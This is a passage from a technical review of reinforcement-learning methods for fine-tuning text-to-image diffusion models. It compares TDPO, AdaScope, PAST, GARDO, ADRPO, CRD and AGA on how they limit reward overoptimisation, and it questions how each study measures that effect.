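Another approach, Euphonium, uses the reward during sampling by adding the gradient of a step-level reward to the sampler's direction of movement. In their survey, Liu, He and Li list it as converging 1.66 times faster on text-to-video generation.

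### A hundred updates per epoch

In each epoch, TDPO generates 256 images and then works through the denoising steps from the noisiest to the last. It makes two updates at each of the 50 steps, or 100 in all, and each update uses that step from 128 of the images. TDPO updates the critic at the same time as the generator.

More updates per epoch leave less data for each update. Zhang and colleagues argue that using fewer denoising steps per update is safer than using fewer images, because images differ more from each other than the steps of a single image do. They expect the step-level rewards to reduce the remaining risk of overfitting to the final score.

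On all three training rewards (the aesthetic score, PickScore and HPSv2), TDPO gained more reward per query than DDPO with either 2 or 100 updates per epoch. TDPO also had better held-out scores, and its pictures were more varied than those from DDPO or AlignProp. At an aesthetic score of about 7, TDPO's pictures included both paintings and photographs.

The comparison with the 100-update DDPO is meant to show that TDPO's benefit does not come from frequent updates alone. But DDPO usually trains on all the steps of one small batch before starting the next. If the 100-update version kept that order, each of its updates used 16 steps from only eight images, and so only eight different rewards, while each TDPO update used 128. The more varied batches could explain much of the difference even if the critic had no effect. A run with TDPO's updates and no critic would have separated the two effects,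 but the published comparisons do not include one.

### Primacy bias and neuron resets

Primacy bias is the tendency of a reinforcement learning network to overfit its early experience, which makes it less able to learn from later experience. TDPO's critic first learns from images that resemble the pretrained generator's, and may keep relying on the same patterns after the images have changed. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the activity of the critic's neurons.

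For a neuron $n$ in a layer of $N$ neurons, with output $a_n(x)$ for input $x$, the activation score is

$$\mathcal A_n=\frac{\mathbb E|a_n(x)|}{\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbb E|a_k(x)|}.$$

If four neurons have average absolute outputs of 0, 0, 1 and 3, the layer's average is 1 and their scores are also 0, 0, 1 and 3. With a threshold of zero, the first two neurons are dormant and the other two are active. Earlier research on reinforcement learning had suggested that dormant neurons reduce a network's capacity to learn, and that resetting them helps.

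In TDPO, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that resetting the critic's dormant neurons made overoptimisation worse. They periodically gave selected neurons new random weights and compared held-out scores at the same training reward. Resetting all the neurons also made overoptimisation worse, though by less, while resetting only the active ones reduced it. TDPO-R is TDPO with the active neurons reset every ten epochs.

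Resetting neurons in the generator did not help. Its LoRA layers had almost no dormant neurons, even late in training. With the threshold raised to 0.1, some neurons counted as dormant, but resetting them made little difference. Resetting the active neurons erased much of what the generator had learned.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that dormant neurons regularise the critic, in effect limiting how far it fits the reward model's flaws, while active neurons reflect the primacy bias. As further evidence, they report that all neurons found dormant at one check were still dormant at the next. But such persistence is common in networks that use ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. A neuron that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so gradient updates to its own weights can't reactivate it.

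One of their extra experiments is hard to reconcile with this account. TDPO-R did even better on held-out PickScore with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. Leaky neurons almost never output exactly zero, so if the threshold stayed at zero, nearly every neuron would have counted as active and TDPO-R would have reset almost the whole critic. With ordinary ReLU, resetting every neuron made overoptimisation worse.

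It is also unclear how a bias in the critic would affect the images. The critic only supplies a baseline, so an overfitted or newly reset critic changes the noise in the generator's updates but not their average direction, except through clipping. Resets might help because they add noise to these updates. Measuring the gradient's variance before and after each reset would test this.

### The KL comparison and unseen prompts

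Zhang and colleagues also added a KL penalty to TDPO and trained it on the aesthetic score. TDPO-R did better than this version on the held-out rewards. However, the published settings omit the strength of the penalty, and a different strength could have changed the result.

Two tests used prompts absent from training. One used eight new animals, including a snail, a lobster and a jellyfish. The other used four prompts that were more complex, such as "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park". TDPO and TDPO-R still outperformed DDPO and AlignProp on the new animals, and their images matched the complex prompts more closely.

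These experiments test a general claim about overoptimisation under narrow conditions. They all used the same generator, LoRA and one random seed, and the aesthetic score and PickScore runs trained on only 45 animal names. The evidence is plotted curves and sample images, with no human study.

### Later reruns of TDPO

Two other papers compared TDPO with DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reported held-out scores. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the official code for both methods, 40 animal prompts and three random seeds. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used animal prompts and a more varied set of 500 prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. LPIPS measures the visual difference between pairs of images, so a higher value means more variety. The last two columns give DDPO's result first and TDPO's second.

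| Rerun | Training reward, DDPO / TDPO | Held-out ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, animals | Aesthetic score, 6.83 / 6.78 | 0.27 / 0.51 | 0.48 / 0.39 |
| Yan, Cheng and colleagues, animals | Aesthetic score, 7 / 7 | 0.97 / −0.47 | 0.581 / 0.412 |
| Yan, Cheng and colleagues, animals | PickScore, 22 / 22 | 0.99 / 0.16 | 0.624 / 0.529 |
| Yan, Cheng and colleagues, Pick-a-Pic | PickScore, 21.79 / 22.94 | 0.196 / 0.504 | 0.629 / 0.635 |

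The results on animal prompts give little support to the claim that TDPO overoptimises less than DDPO. TDPO's images were less varied than DDPO's in all three animal comparisons, and its ImageReward score was far lower in two of them. Its higher score in the first comparison is weak evidence, because the standard deviations were 1.01 for DDPO and 0.47 for TDPO. But on the Pick-a-Pic prompts, TDPO had a higher training reward and a higher held-out score, so it may work better with a larger and more varied prompt set.

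The two groups also got different results for DDPO itself. At similar aesthetic scores, its held-out ImageReward was 0.27 in one study and 0.97 in the other. Differences in settings or random seeds can evidently matter as much as the choice of method. Neither paper mentions neuron resets in its TDPO runs, so the evidence for TDPO-R still comes only from the original experiments.

The claim of faster learning has held up better. Lee and colleagues reached about the same reward with TDPO after 100 epochs as with DDPO after 400. Yan, Cheng and colleagues report that TDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7 in 9.45 hours, compared with 12.3 for DDPO, and a PickScore of 22 in 12.7 hours, compared with 13.2. Each batch took 6.37 minutes with TDPO and 4.55 with DDPO, so these times imply that TDPO needed about 45% fewer batches for the aesthetic score and 31% fewer for PickScore, though it saved only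 23% and 4% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also show that a similar aesthetic score is possible with much less damage. Their method, DAV, considers several candidates at each denoising step, favours those whose predicted finished images score well, and then trains the generator to imitate the results. A version with a KL penalty reached an aesthetic score of 6.99, with an ImageReward of 1.13 and an LPIPS of 0.58, compared with 0.90 and 0.65 for the pretrained model. But DAV needs many reward evaluations, roughly 200 per image with four candidates at each of 50 steps.

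### Leaving out the first and last steps: AdaScope

*Do Less, Achieve More* introduces AdaScope, which keeps the final reward of an existing method such as DDPO but applies it to fewer steps. Yan, Cheng and colleagues argue that the earliest steps are so chaotic that the final score carries little information about them, which makes their gradients noisy. By the last steps, the picture has settled, and further training mostly teaches the generator to add small details that exploit the reward model.

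At each step, AdaScope predicts the finished image and scores it with both CLIP, for its match to the prompt, and the training reward. It then looks at how much each score changes from one step to the next:

$$\Delta S_t=\text{CLIP}_{t-1}-\text{CLIP}_t,\qquad \Delta P_t=r_{t-1}-r_t.$$

Training covers the denoising steps from the point where $\Delta S_t$ stops fluctuating to the point where $\Delta P_t$ stops fluctuating. On average, this kept steps 5.3 to 31.8 out of 50, a little over half. As written, the rule for choosing the last step tests whether the gain in reward has become steady, so a reward still rising at a constant rate would also satisfy it.

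The theoretical case rests on the correlation between neighbouring noisy images, which rises as generation goes on. If each number in a clean image has a variance of 1, the formula simplifies to

$$\operatorname{Corr}(x_t,x_{t+1})=\sqrt{1-\beta_{t+1}},$$

where $\beta_{t+1}$ is the amount of noise that the pretraining procedure adds at that step. This depends only on the noise schedule. It supports the idea that pictures settle over time, but it gives no information about when a particular reward stops improving.

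To measure overoptimisation at matched training rewards, Yan, Cheng and colleagues trained four methods on animal prompts, with and without AdaScope, until each reached an aesthetic score of 7. DPOK is a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, and D3PO learns from pairwise preferences. Each cell shows the result without AdaScope, then with it.

| Base method | Hours to reach 7 | Held-out ImageReward | LPIPS |
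|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 → 5.16 | 0.97 → 1.03 | 0.581 → 0.672 |
| DPOK | 14.8 → 6.98 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 0.623 → 0.674 |
| D3PO | 19.7 → 13.5 | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.620 → 0.665 |
| TDPO | 9.45 → 4.37 | −0.47 → 0.07 | 0.412 → 0.604 |

AdaScope cut training time by 31% to 58% and increased variety in every case. ImageReward improved for every method except D3PO, but the gains for DDPO and DPOK are small and the table has no error estimates. With PickScore as the training reward, ImageReward rose from 0.16 to 0.67 for TDPO and by 0.01 to 0.04 for the other three methods. In most cases AdaScope did not worsen overoptimisation, and it helped most where overoptimisation had done the most damage.

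AdaScope saves time partly because each batch runs faster and partly because it needs fewer batches. With AdaScope, a DDPO batch took 2.65 minutes instead of 4.55, a reduction of 42%. The comparison would favour AdaScope less if it counted reward queries, because AdaScope scores predicted images during denoising, while DDPO scores only the finished image.

An ablation compared the adaptive range with fixed ones. Training on steps 5 to 32 for every prompt was slightly faster, at 2.45 minutes per batch, but the adaptive version gained more reward. These runs tracked only the training reward, so it is still unknown whether the better held-out scores came from dropping the early steps or the late ones, or whether a fixed range would also have produced them.

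AdaScope also chooses different steps from reward-gradient methods. It usually drops the last 18, while DRaFT-1 takes its gradient from the final step alone. Both choices can work because all the steps share one set of weights.

### Stopping early and rewarding distance from the noise: PAST

In *PAST*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a method that also saves generation time by stopping the sampler once the picture seems complete. Yan and Peng also led the work on AdaScope, so the two sets of results are not independent.

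PAST checks two conditions before it stops sampling. For the first, a small network estimates how clean the current image is on a scale from 0 to 1, which it learns by distinguishing the first ten noisy images of each run from the last ten. The second uses the generator's attention maps, which show the parts of the image that each word influences. Beforehand, a language model finds groups of words in the prompt whose maps should cover the same area, such as "green" and "rabbit" in "a green rabbit". The sampler returns the current image once it is clean enough and the maps agree and have stopped changing, which happens after 31 of the usual 50 steps on average.

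The other part of PAST is an intrinsic reward, a bonus that does not depend on the reward model. It is the squared distance between the current image and the noise it started from, and it encourages the generator to remove noise quickly. Writing $\alpha_t$ for the estimated cleanliness, the full objective is

$$\mathbb E\Big[r(x_0,c)+\sum_t(1-\alpha_t)\lVert x_t-x_T\rVert^2-\sum_t\alpha_t D_{\mathrm{KL},t}\Big].$$

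Early in generation, $\alpha_t$ is small and the bonus dominates. Later, the KL penalty dominates and keeps the generator close to the pretrained model.

The bonus is also a proxy, and the generator could raise it by making the numbers in the image larger. Yan, Peng and colleagues derive a formula for the policy that maximises the combined objective. They treat this formula as a guarantee of stable training, but it does not show that the objective matches true quality.

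With Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding PAST to DDPO cut the time to reach an aesthetic score of 6 from 6.67 hours to 2.22, and adding it to DPOK cut the time from 12.65 hours to 4.59. After 20,000 training samples, DDPO had reached an aesthetic score of 5.64 without PAST and 5.90 with it.

Yan, Peng and colleagues assess overoptimisation mainly through sample images. In one set, a generator trained with the intrinsic reward and no other part of PAST avoids the repeated styles and backgrounds that they treat as signs of reward hacking. But in their ablation, they report that using the intrinsic reward alone can lead to collapse through excessive exploration.

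A test of early stopping gives more direct evidence, although it had a different purpose. It compares DDPO and PAST models that were both trained until they scored 6.5 for aesthetics under full-length sampling.

| Model and sampling | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, all 50 steps | 6.50 | 21.72 | 1.00 | 0.579 |
| PAST, all 50 steps | 6.50 | 21.84 | 1.01 | 0.587 |
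| DDPO, stopped at step 31 | 6.06 | 19.74 | 0.76 | 0.580 |
| PAST, stopped at step 31 | 6.17 | 20.89 | 0.79 | 0.581 |
| PAST, adaptive stopping | 6.47 | 22.27 | 0.98 | 0.593 |

Adaptive stopping preserved quality far better than stopping every image at step 31. But with full-length sampling, DDPO and PAST had almost the same held-out scores. PAST reached this level of reward faster but showed little sign of overoptimising less than DDPO at that level.

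A separate comparison favours PAST much more strongly. Its FID was 50.2, compared with 95.2 for DDPO and 101.4 for TDPO, and its LPIPS was 0.651, compared with 0.601 and 0.517. Yan, Peng and colleagues do not give the training rewards at which they measured these scores, so some of the gap may reflect how far each model had moved from its starting point. PAST also includes a KL penalty, which DDPO and TDPO lack, so the comparison cannot separate the penalty's effect from that of early stopping.

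## Penalties for moving away from the original model

KL penalties limit overoptimisation but slow training, and several newer methods try to keep the protection at a lower cost.

### The ideal model under a KL penalty

With a proxy reward $\tilde R$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, training maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}\big[\tilde R(x)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

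The best possible model for this objective, which GDRO used as its training target, is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$p^*(x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for $\tilde R$ and putting the result back into the objective gives

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p^*).$$

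The first term is the same for every model, and the second is zero only when $\pi=p^*$, so no other model does better.

He and colleagues compare two images, $a$ and $b$, by dividing their probabilities, which removes $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(b)}=e^{(\tilde R(a)-\tilde R(b))/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}.$$

If two images are equally likely under the reference model and their proxy rewards differ by 0.1, the ideal model at $\beta=0.04$ produces the higher-scoring image $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times as often as the other. At $\beta=0.01$ the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal model produces only the highest-scoring image, provided that a single image has the highest score. Fully optimising the objective with a very weak penalty therefore leads to collapse.

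These factors show how sensitive the ideal model is to $\beta$, but they do not apply directly to a training run. GRPO trains on advantages instead of raw rewards and applies the penalty at each denoising step, so the same $\beta$ can produce a stronger or weaker penalty in different implementations.

In the bakery example, all images with correct signs have the same proxy reward, and the reference model makes five good ones for every ugly one. The ideal model keeps that ratio at any $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, 77% of its images are good photographs with correct signs, 15% are ugly images with correct signs, and 8% have misspelt signs. Its true quality is 7.9, compared with 6.6 for the reference model. The late model, which makes 70% ugly images, is not ideal for any $\beta$ because it has moved further from the reference model than it needed to for the reward it gets.

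Suppose that a learned reward model scores ugly signs 0.1 higher than good ones. At $\beta=0.04$, this difference multiplies the odds of an ugly sign by about 12. That outweighs the original model's five-to-one preference for good signs, so the ideal model makes about 2.4 ugly signs for every good one. Good signs stay in the majority only if $\beta$ is above about 0.062. The penalty protects against a flaw in the reward if the flaw is small compared with $\beta$, or if the original model almost never makes the images that the flaw over-rewards.

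### Why the penalty slows learning

The penalty also holds back real improvements, because it discourages images that the reference model rarely draws, even when they are rare only because they are difficult. Suppose a prompt asks for four giraffes, and the reference model draws four only once for every 1,000 times it draws three. GenEval's counting rule gives an image with four giraffes a reward of 1 and an image with three a reward of 0.75. At $\beta=0.04$, this difference multiplies the odds of drawing four rather than three by about 520, so even a model that perfectly maximised reward minus the penalty would still draw three about two times in three. At $\beta=0.01$, it would almost always draw four.

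Learning slows well before the model reaches this ideal. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* writes the gradient of the penalised objective as

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\Big(r(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\Big)\Big].$$

The penalty effectively reduces each image's reward by $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the image has become than under the reference model. At $\beta=0.04$, the reward of an image that has become 12 times likelier is reduced by 0.1. If the image's original reward was 0.1 higher than the alternatives', this cancels the advantage and training no longer favours it.

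This average covers only images that the current model produces, which makes the penalty a weaker defence against collapse. If one kind of picture falls from 10% of the output to 0.1%, the penalty at $\beta=0.04$ adds 0.18 to its effective reward. But with 24 images per group, only about one group in 42 would contain such a picture, so the model would seldom receive this correction.

### What the penalty costs in practice

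He and colleagues, who developed GARDO, measured the downside on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with separate training runs on the GenEval and OCR rewards. They then scored the models on DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. The variety column is 100 times the average distance between images for the same prompt, measured on features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network.

| Model | GenEval accuracy, 2,000 steps | HPSv3 | Variety | OCR accuracy, 600 steps | HPSv3 | Variety |
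|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO without its variety term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
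| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

After 2,000 steps without a penalty, GRPO had raised GenEval accuracy from 0.63 to 0.95, but HPSv3 had fallen from 9.70 to 6.73. With a penalty ($\beta=0.01$), HPSv3 rose slightly, to 10.17, but accuracy reached only 0.81 in the same number of steps. The OCR runs show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

The penalised runs also leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, so the third row is the fairer comparison. Using it changes the results little. On GenEval, the penalty still lowers accuracy by 13 points and raises HPSv3 by 3.26.

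The penalty lowers accuracy partly by slowing training. He and colleagues repeated the GenEval test with DiffusionNFT, which does not use step probabilities. After 400 steps, the GenEval score was 0.94 with no penalty and 0.72 with $\beta=0.04$. The penalised run took 1,200 steps to reach 0.90. Its HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and its PickScore from 22.54 to 21.96 during the extra training, so the penalty protected these scores less well in the longer run. Its HPSv3 was still much higher than the 5.66 of the unpenalised model, which had a similar accuracy.

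He and colleagues used a counting task to test whether the penalty also stops a model from learning things the original could not do. They trained on prompts for one to nine objects, then asked for ten. Accuracy on the training task was 0.77 without a penalty, 0.56 with $\beta=0.01$ and 0.41 with $\beta=0.04$. On ten objects, the original model was right 1% of the time, and the three trained models were right 28%, 27% and 9% of the time, respectively. The weaker penalty therefore lowered accuracy a lot on the training task but hardly at all on ten objects.

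### GARDO: penalising the disputed images

He and colleagues argue that a penalty is needed only where the proxy reward is wrong. Their method, GARDO (for "gated and adaptive regularization with diversity-aware optimization"), uses two other reward models to look for such images, the LAION aesthetic score and ImageReward. For each reward it calculates an image's win rate $w$, the share of the batch that the image outscores. The measure of dispute is

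$$U(x)=w_{\text{proxy}}(x)-\tfrac12\big[w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)+w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big].$$

An image of an ugly sign that beats 90% of the batch on spelling, but only 20% and 30% on the other two scores, has a dispute of 0.65. A good photograph with win rates of 90%, 80% and 90% has a dispute of 0.05. For each prompt, GARDO applies the KL penalty, with $\beta=0.04$, to roughly the tenth of the images with the highest dispute, which is two or three images in a group of 24.

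During training, the penalised share grows when the average dispute exceeds every value from the last 20 rounds and shrinks when the average falls below them all. As written, this rule unintentionally responds only to ties, because without them the average win rate is the same for every reward model and the average dispute is always zero. Ties in the proxy reward lower the average dispute, and they become more common as more signs reach a perfect spelling score. The penalised share then shrinks, whether or not the pictures are getting worse.

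GARDO's second part replaces the reference model with a copy of the current model whenever the KL term passes 0.0001, and at least every 100 updates. The penalty therefore stays small, and the model can keep moving away from the original.

The third part of GARDO gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. It multiplies each positive advantage by $d_i$, the image's distance to its nearest neighbour in DINOv3's feature space. If two images have an advantage of 0.4 and distances of 0.3 and 0.05, their new advantages are 0.12 and 0.02. Negative advantages are unchanged, so bad images are not rewarded for being unusual. The original model's images are only about 0.22 apart on average, and nearest neighbours are closer still. As written, the rule therefore makes nearly all positive advantages several times smaller while leaving negative ones at full size, which shifts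 training towards avoiding bad images.

### How well GARDO's results hold up

GARDO reached the same GenEval accuracy as unpenalised GRPO in the same number of steps, and its HPSv3 score fell about 85% less. HPSv3 still ended at 9.27, below the original model's 9.70, while PickScore ended at 22.34, almost level with the original's 22.40. GARDO also did better than unpenalised GRPO on the counting test, with 38% accuracy on ten objects.

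He and colleagues present five quality measures as unseen, but GARDO uses two of them, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, to decide which images to penalise. Although the generator does not train on these scores directly, a method that penalises images for scoring badly on them should do well on them. The other three measures, HPSv3, PickScore and CLIP's text-matching score, are therefore better evidence. The variety measure has a similar problem, because DINOv3 both shapes the advantages and measures the result.

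GARDO's average penalty is also weak, because applying $\beta=0.04$ to a tenth of the images gives an average of 0.004, less than half the 0.01 in the ordinary penalised run. Some of the faster learning may come from this lower average or from the refreshed reference, rather than from a good choice of images. The published comparisons do not separate the effect of the gate from that of the refreshed reference. They also do not include a run that penalises a random tenth of the images, which would test the gate.

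GARDO also needs extra computation that step counts don't include, because each image requires three reward queries instead of one, plus a pass through DINOv3. He and colleagues call the overhead of the two extra reward models negligible, which is reasonable for small networks, but they are less sure that the method would scale to video. Training directly on all three rewards would use the same reward queries, but when they tried this with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the OCR score rose much more slowly than with GARDO.

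*Beyond the Dirac Delta* provides a more independent test by comparing image variety at matched reward, using PickScore and HPSv2 as training rewards. The table shows DreamSim diversity, the average perceptual distance between images, for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore. The paper's own method, DRIFT, adds a reward for variety, adds noise to the prompt during training and chooses training images from twice as many candidates.

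| Model | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.647 |
| GRPO | 0.376 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.401 |
| GARDO | 0.444 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 |

GARDO beat the ordinary penalty on this measure of variety in all four combinations of generator and reward, but did worse on two other measures in two of the four. Every method lost a large part of the original model's variety.

The ordinary KL penalty added very little variety at matched reward, but in the *Flow-GRPO* experiments it prevented most of the loss of image quality at the same GenEval accuracy. The kind of reward may explain the difference. Many images can get the maximum score under a counting rule, and the ideal penalised model produces these images in the same proportions as the original model, as it did with the correct bakery signs. PickScore gives almost every image a different score, so raising the average requires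 producing some images more often than others that the original model made equally often.

### ADRPO and CRD: opposite ways to adapt the penalty

*Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes ADRPO, which relaxes the penalty for images that score well by replacing its fixed strength with $\beta_0-A$, where $A$ is the image's advantage. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the reverse. Its method, CRD, multiplies the penalty by the image's raw reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the model stays close to the original on images that score well and is free to change on images that score badly.

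The table compares the three methods' penalties on each bakery sign image, as multiples of the base strength. It assumes a base strength of 1 for ADRPO, an average reward of 0.77, and a GARDO gate that selects the ugly image for a penalty.

| Image | Proxy reward | GARDO | ADRPO | CRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, good photo | 1.00 | 0 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Correct, ugly image | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
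| Misspelt, good photo | 0.67 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.67 |

ADRPO and CRD cannot distinguish images that are really better from images that exploit the reward model, because they use only the proxy reward. GARDO can, but it needs other reward models. ADRPO's rule looks risky for overoptimisation, since images that exploit a reward model are by definition among the highest scorers.

ADRPO worked well in Fan and colleagues' tests all the same, and its loss for flow models suggests why. For one noisy image, let $v$ be the velocity the model predicts, $u$ the velocity that leads to the generated image, and $v_{\text{ref}}$ the original model's prediction. The loss is

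$$A\,\lVert v-u\rVert^2+(\beta_0-A)\,\lVert v-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$v=v_{\text{ref}}+\frac{A}{\beta_0}\,(u-v_{\text{ref}}).$$

With $\beta_0=1$, an image with an advantage of 0.5 pulls the prediction halfway from the original model's prediction towards the one that fits the image. An image with an advantage of −0.5 pushes it the same distance in the opposite direction. Fan and colleagues clip the advantage to between −1 and 1, so each image's target stays within a limited distance of the original model's fixed prediction. With a fixed penalty of 1, an image with an advantage of −1 would have no target, and the loss would keep pushing the prediction away from the image. ADRPO's benefit may therefore come largely from stability.

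Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIP's text-matching score. Their method, ADRPO, raised that score from 29.27 to 32.97, while variety stayed about the same (5.13, compared with 5.08 for the original model). PickScore, which was not used in training, rose from 20.81 to 22.78. An earlier method with a fixed penalty reached a CLIP score of 31.42 and a PickScore of 20.97, but its variety fell to 3.86. That method also cannot push the model away from bad images, because it gives no image a negative weight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

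Their other experiments isolate the effect of the adaptive penalty better, because the penalty is added to ordinary GRPO. On a benchmark of questions about audio, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 68.6% before training, 74.2% after GRPO and 76.0% after GRPO with ADRPO. A small language model reached about five times the reward with ADRPO that it did with GRPO alone, but it was trained on that same reward, so the result is weak evidence about overoptimisation.

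Like GDRO, CRD uses an implied reward that measures how much better the current model predicts an image than a reference model does. CRD matches differences within a group, rather than proportions as GDRO does. For each image, it subtracts the group averages from the real and implied rewards respectively, then penalises the squared gap between the two results. Subtracting the averages removes the unknown constant $\beta\log Z$, which is the same for every image with the same prompt.

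CRD also changes which model the penalty points to. Stable Diffusion normally uses classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between predictions made with and without the prompt:

$$v^{\gamma}=\gamma\,v_{\text{prompt}}+(1-\gamma)\,v_{\text{no prompt}}.$$

Fast training methods often leave out guidance ($\gamma=1$) because it doubles the number of network evaluations. But the unguided original model is a poor one to stay close to, with a GenEval accuracy of 0.28, compared with 0.63 at the usual $\gamma=4.5$. CRD generates its training images without guidance but penalises distance from the guided original. On its own, this penalty would train the model to reproduce guided images without guidance.

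Zhu and colleagues report that CRD reached a GenEval accuracy of 0.93 after about 415,000 generated images, and that no held-out score fell. ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 0.98 and PickScore from 22.34 to 22.48. They list *Flow-GRPO* with a KL penalty at a GenEval accuracy of 0.95, an ImageReward of 1.03 and a PickScore of 22.37, so CRD's main advantage over it is faster training.

The OCR results suggest that much of the benefit comes from guidance. Without it, Advantage Weighted Matching scored 0.97 on OCR, but its ImageReward fell to −0.64. With guidance, it scored 0.96 on both. CRD scored 0.92 on OCR and 0.87 on ImageReward. Zhu and colleagues took the results of Advantage Weighted Matching and DiffusionNFT from early checkpoints, before the worst of their reward hacking, so these comparisons may favour those two methods.

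In CRD's ablations, a stronger penalty slowed training but usually gave better-looking images. Scaling the penalty by the reward recovered some of the speed with little visible loss of quality. The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on speed because it comes from a small set of sample images.

### What a moving reference gives up

GARDO's refreshed reference raises a difficulty that Zhu and colleagues work out for an ideal case. Suppose training reaches the best penalised model, copies it into the reference and starts again. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ once more, so after $K$ stages

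$$p^{(K)}(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{K r(x)/\beta}.$$

This is the ideal model for a single penalty of strength $\beta/K$. After four stages at $\beta=0.04$, the image that scored 0.1 higher is 22,000 times as likely as the other, up from 12 times after one stage. A single penalty of $\beta=0.01$ gives the same ratio. A 2,000-step GARDO run goes through at least 20 reference models. If every stage reached its ideal, even a penalty on all the images would end up as weak as a single penalty of $\beta=0.002$.

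Real training stops well short of the ideal between refreshes, so this calculation exaggerates the drift. But it does show that a moving reference limits how fast the model can change, much as PPO's clipping does, and not how far it can eventually go. GARDO's longer OCR run fits this description. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, OCR accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, PickScore from 22.41 to 22.31 and variety from 21.6 to 21.0. These small declines had not stopped by step 1,400.

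Zhu and colleagues studied CRD, which uses a moving reference to calculate the implied reward. When the reference followed the current model quickly, the OCR reward rose faster, but the distance from the original model became large and unstable, and the pictures degraded into plain text on flat backgrounds. A slower-moving reference prevented this.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of resets. It compared $k$ resets at strength $\beta$ with one uninterrupted run at $\beta/k$ in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The proxy rewards were roughly the same, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The ideal solution cannot explain this difference, so the path of training must also matter. The result suggests that resets work better than a weak fixed penalty, but it does not show that they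 protect as well as a fixed penalty at the full strength $\beta$.

CRD and *When Anchors Shift the Target* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) both use a moving reference for stability and a frozen one for long-run protection. Cao, Zhou and colleagues study methods that, like ADRPO, train a flow model to match the velocities of good images and avoid those of bad ones. The push away from a bad image grows as the model gets further from it, which can make training diverge. DiffusionNFT and several related methods prevent this by tying the model to a recent copy of itself, but this also changes what the model learns from good images.

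Their method, AGA, uses the recent copy only for bad images:

$$\text{update}=\begin{cases}A\,(u-v), & A\ge 0,\\ A\,(u-v_{\text{copy}}), & A<0.\end{cases}$$

A good image stops changing the model once the model's prediction $v$ reaches the target $u$. The size of the update from a bad image depends on the copy's prediction, so it does not grow as the model moves away. Cao and colleagues point out that this rule does not limit long-run drift, so they add a penalty for distance from the frozen original model with guidance.

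DiffusionNFT's results depended heavily on how quickly the copy followed the model. When Cao and colleagues trained it on PickScore, it reached 22.39 with a copy that followed closely early in training, but fell to 17.06 with one that lagged from the start. AGA improved with both, reaching 23.25 and 22.75 respectively.

Pointing the frozen penalty at the guided model does more than limit movement. For a penalty of strength $\tau$, Cao and colleagues show that

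$$\mathbb E_q[r]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\mu_\gamma)=\mathbb E_q\Big[r+\tau\log\frac{\mu_\gamma}{\mu_1}\Big]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\mu_1),$$

where $q$ is the model in training, $\mu_\gamma$ the guided original and $\mu_1$ the unguided one. Staying close to the guided model is the same as staying close to the unguided one while also earning a reward for images that guidance makes more likely. For a reward that only counts objects, this adds a rough measure of general quality.

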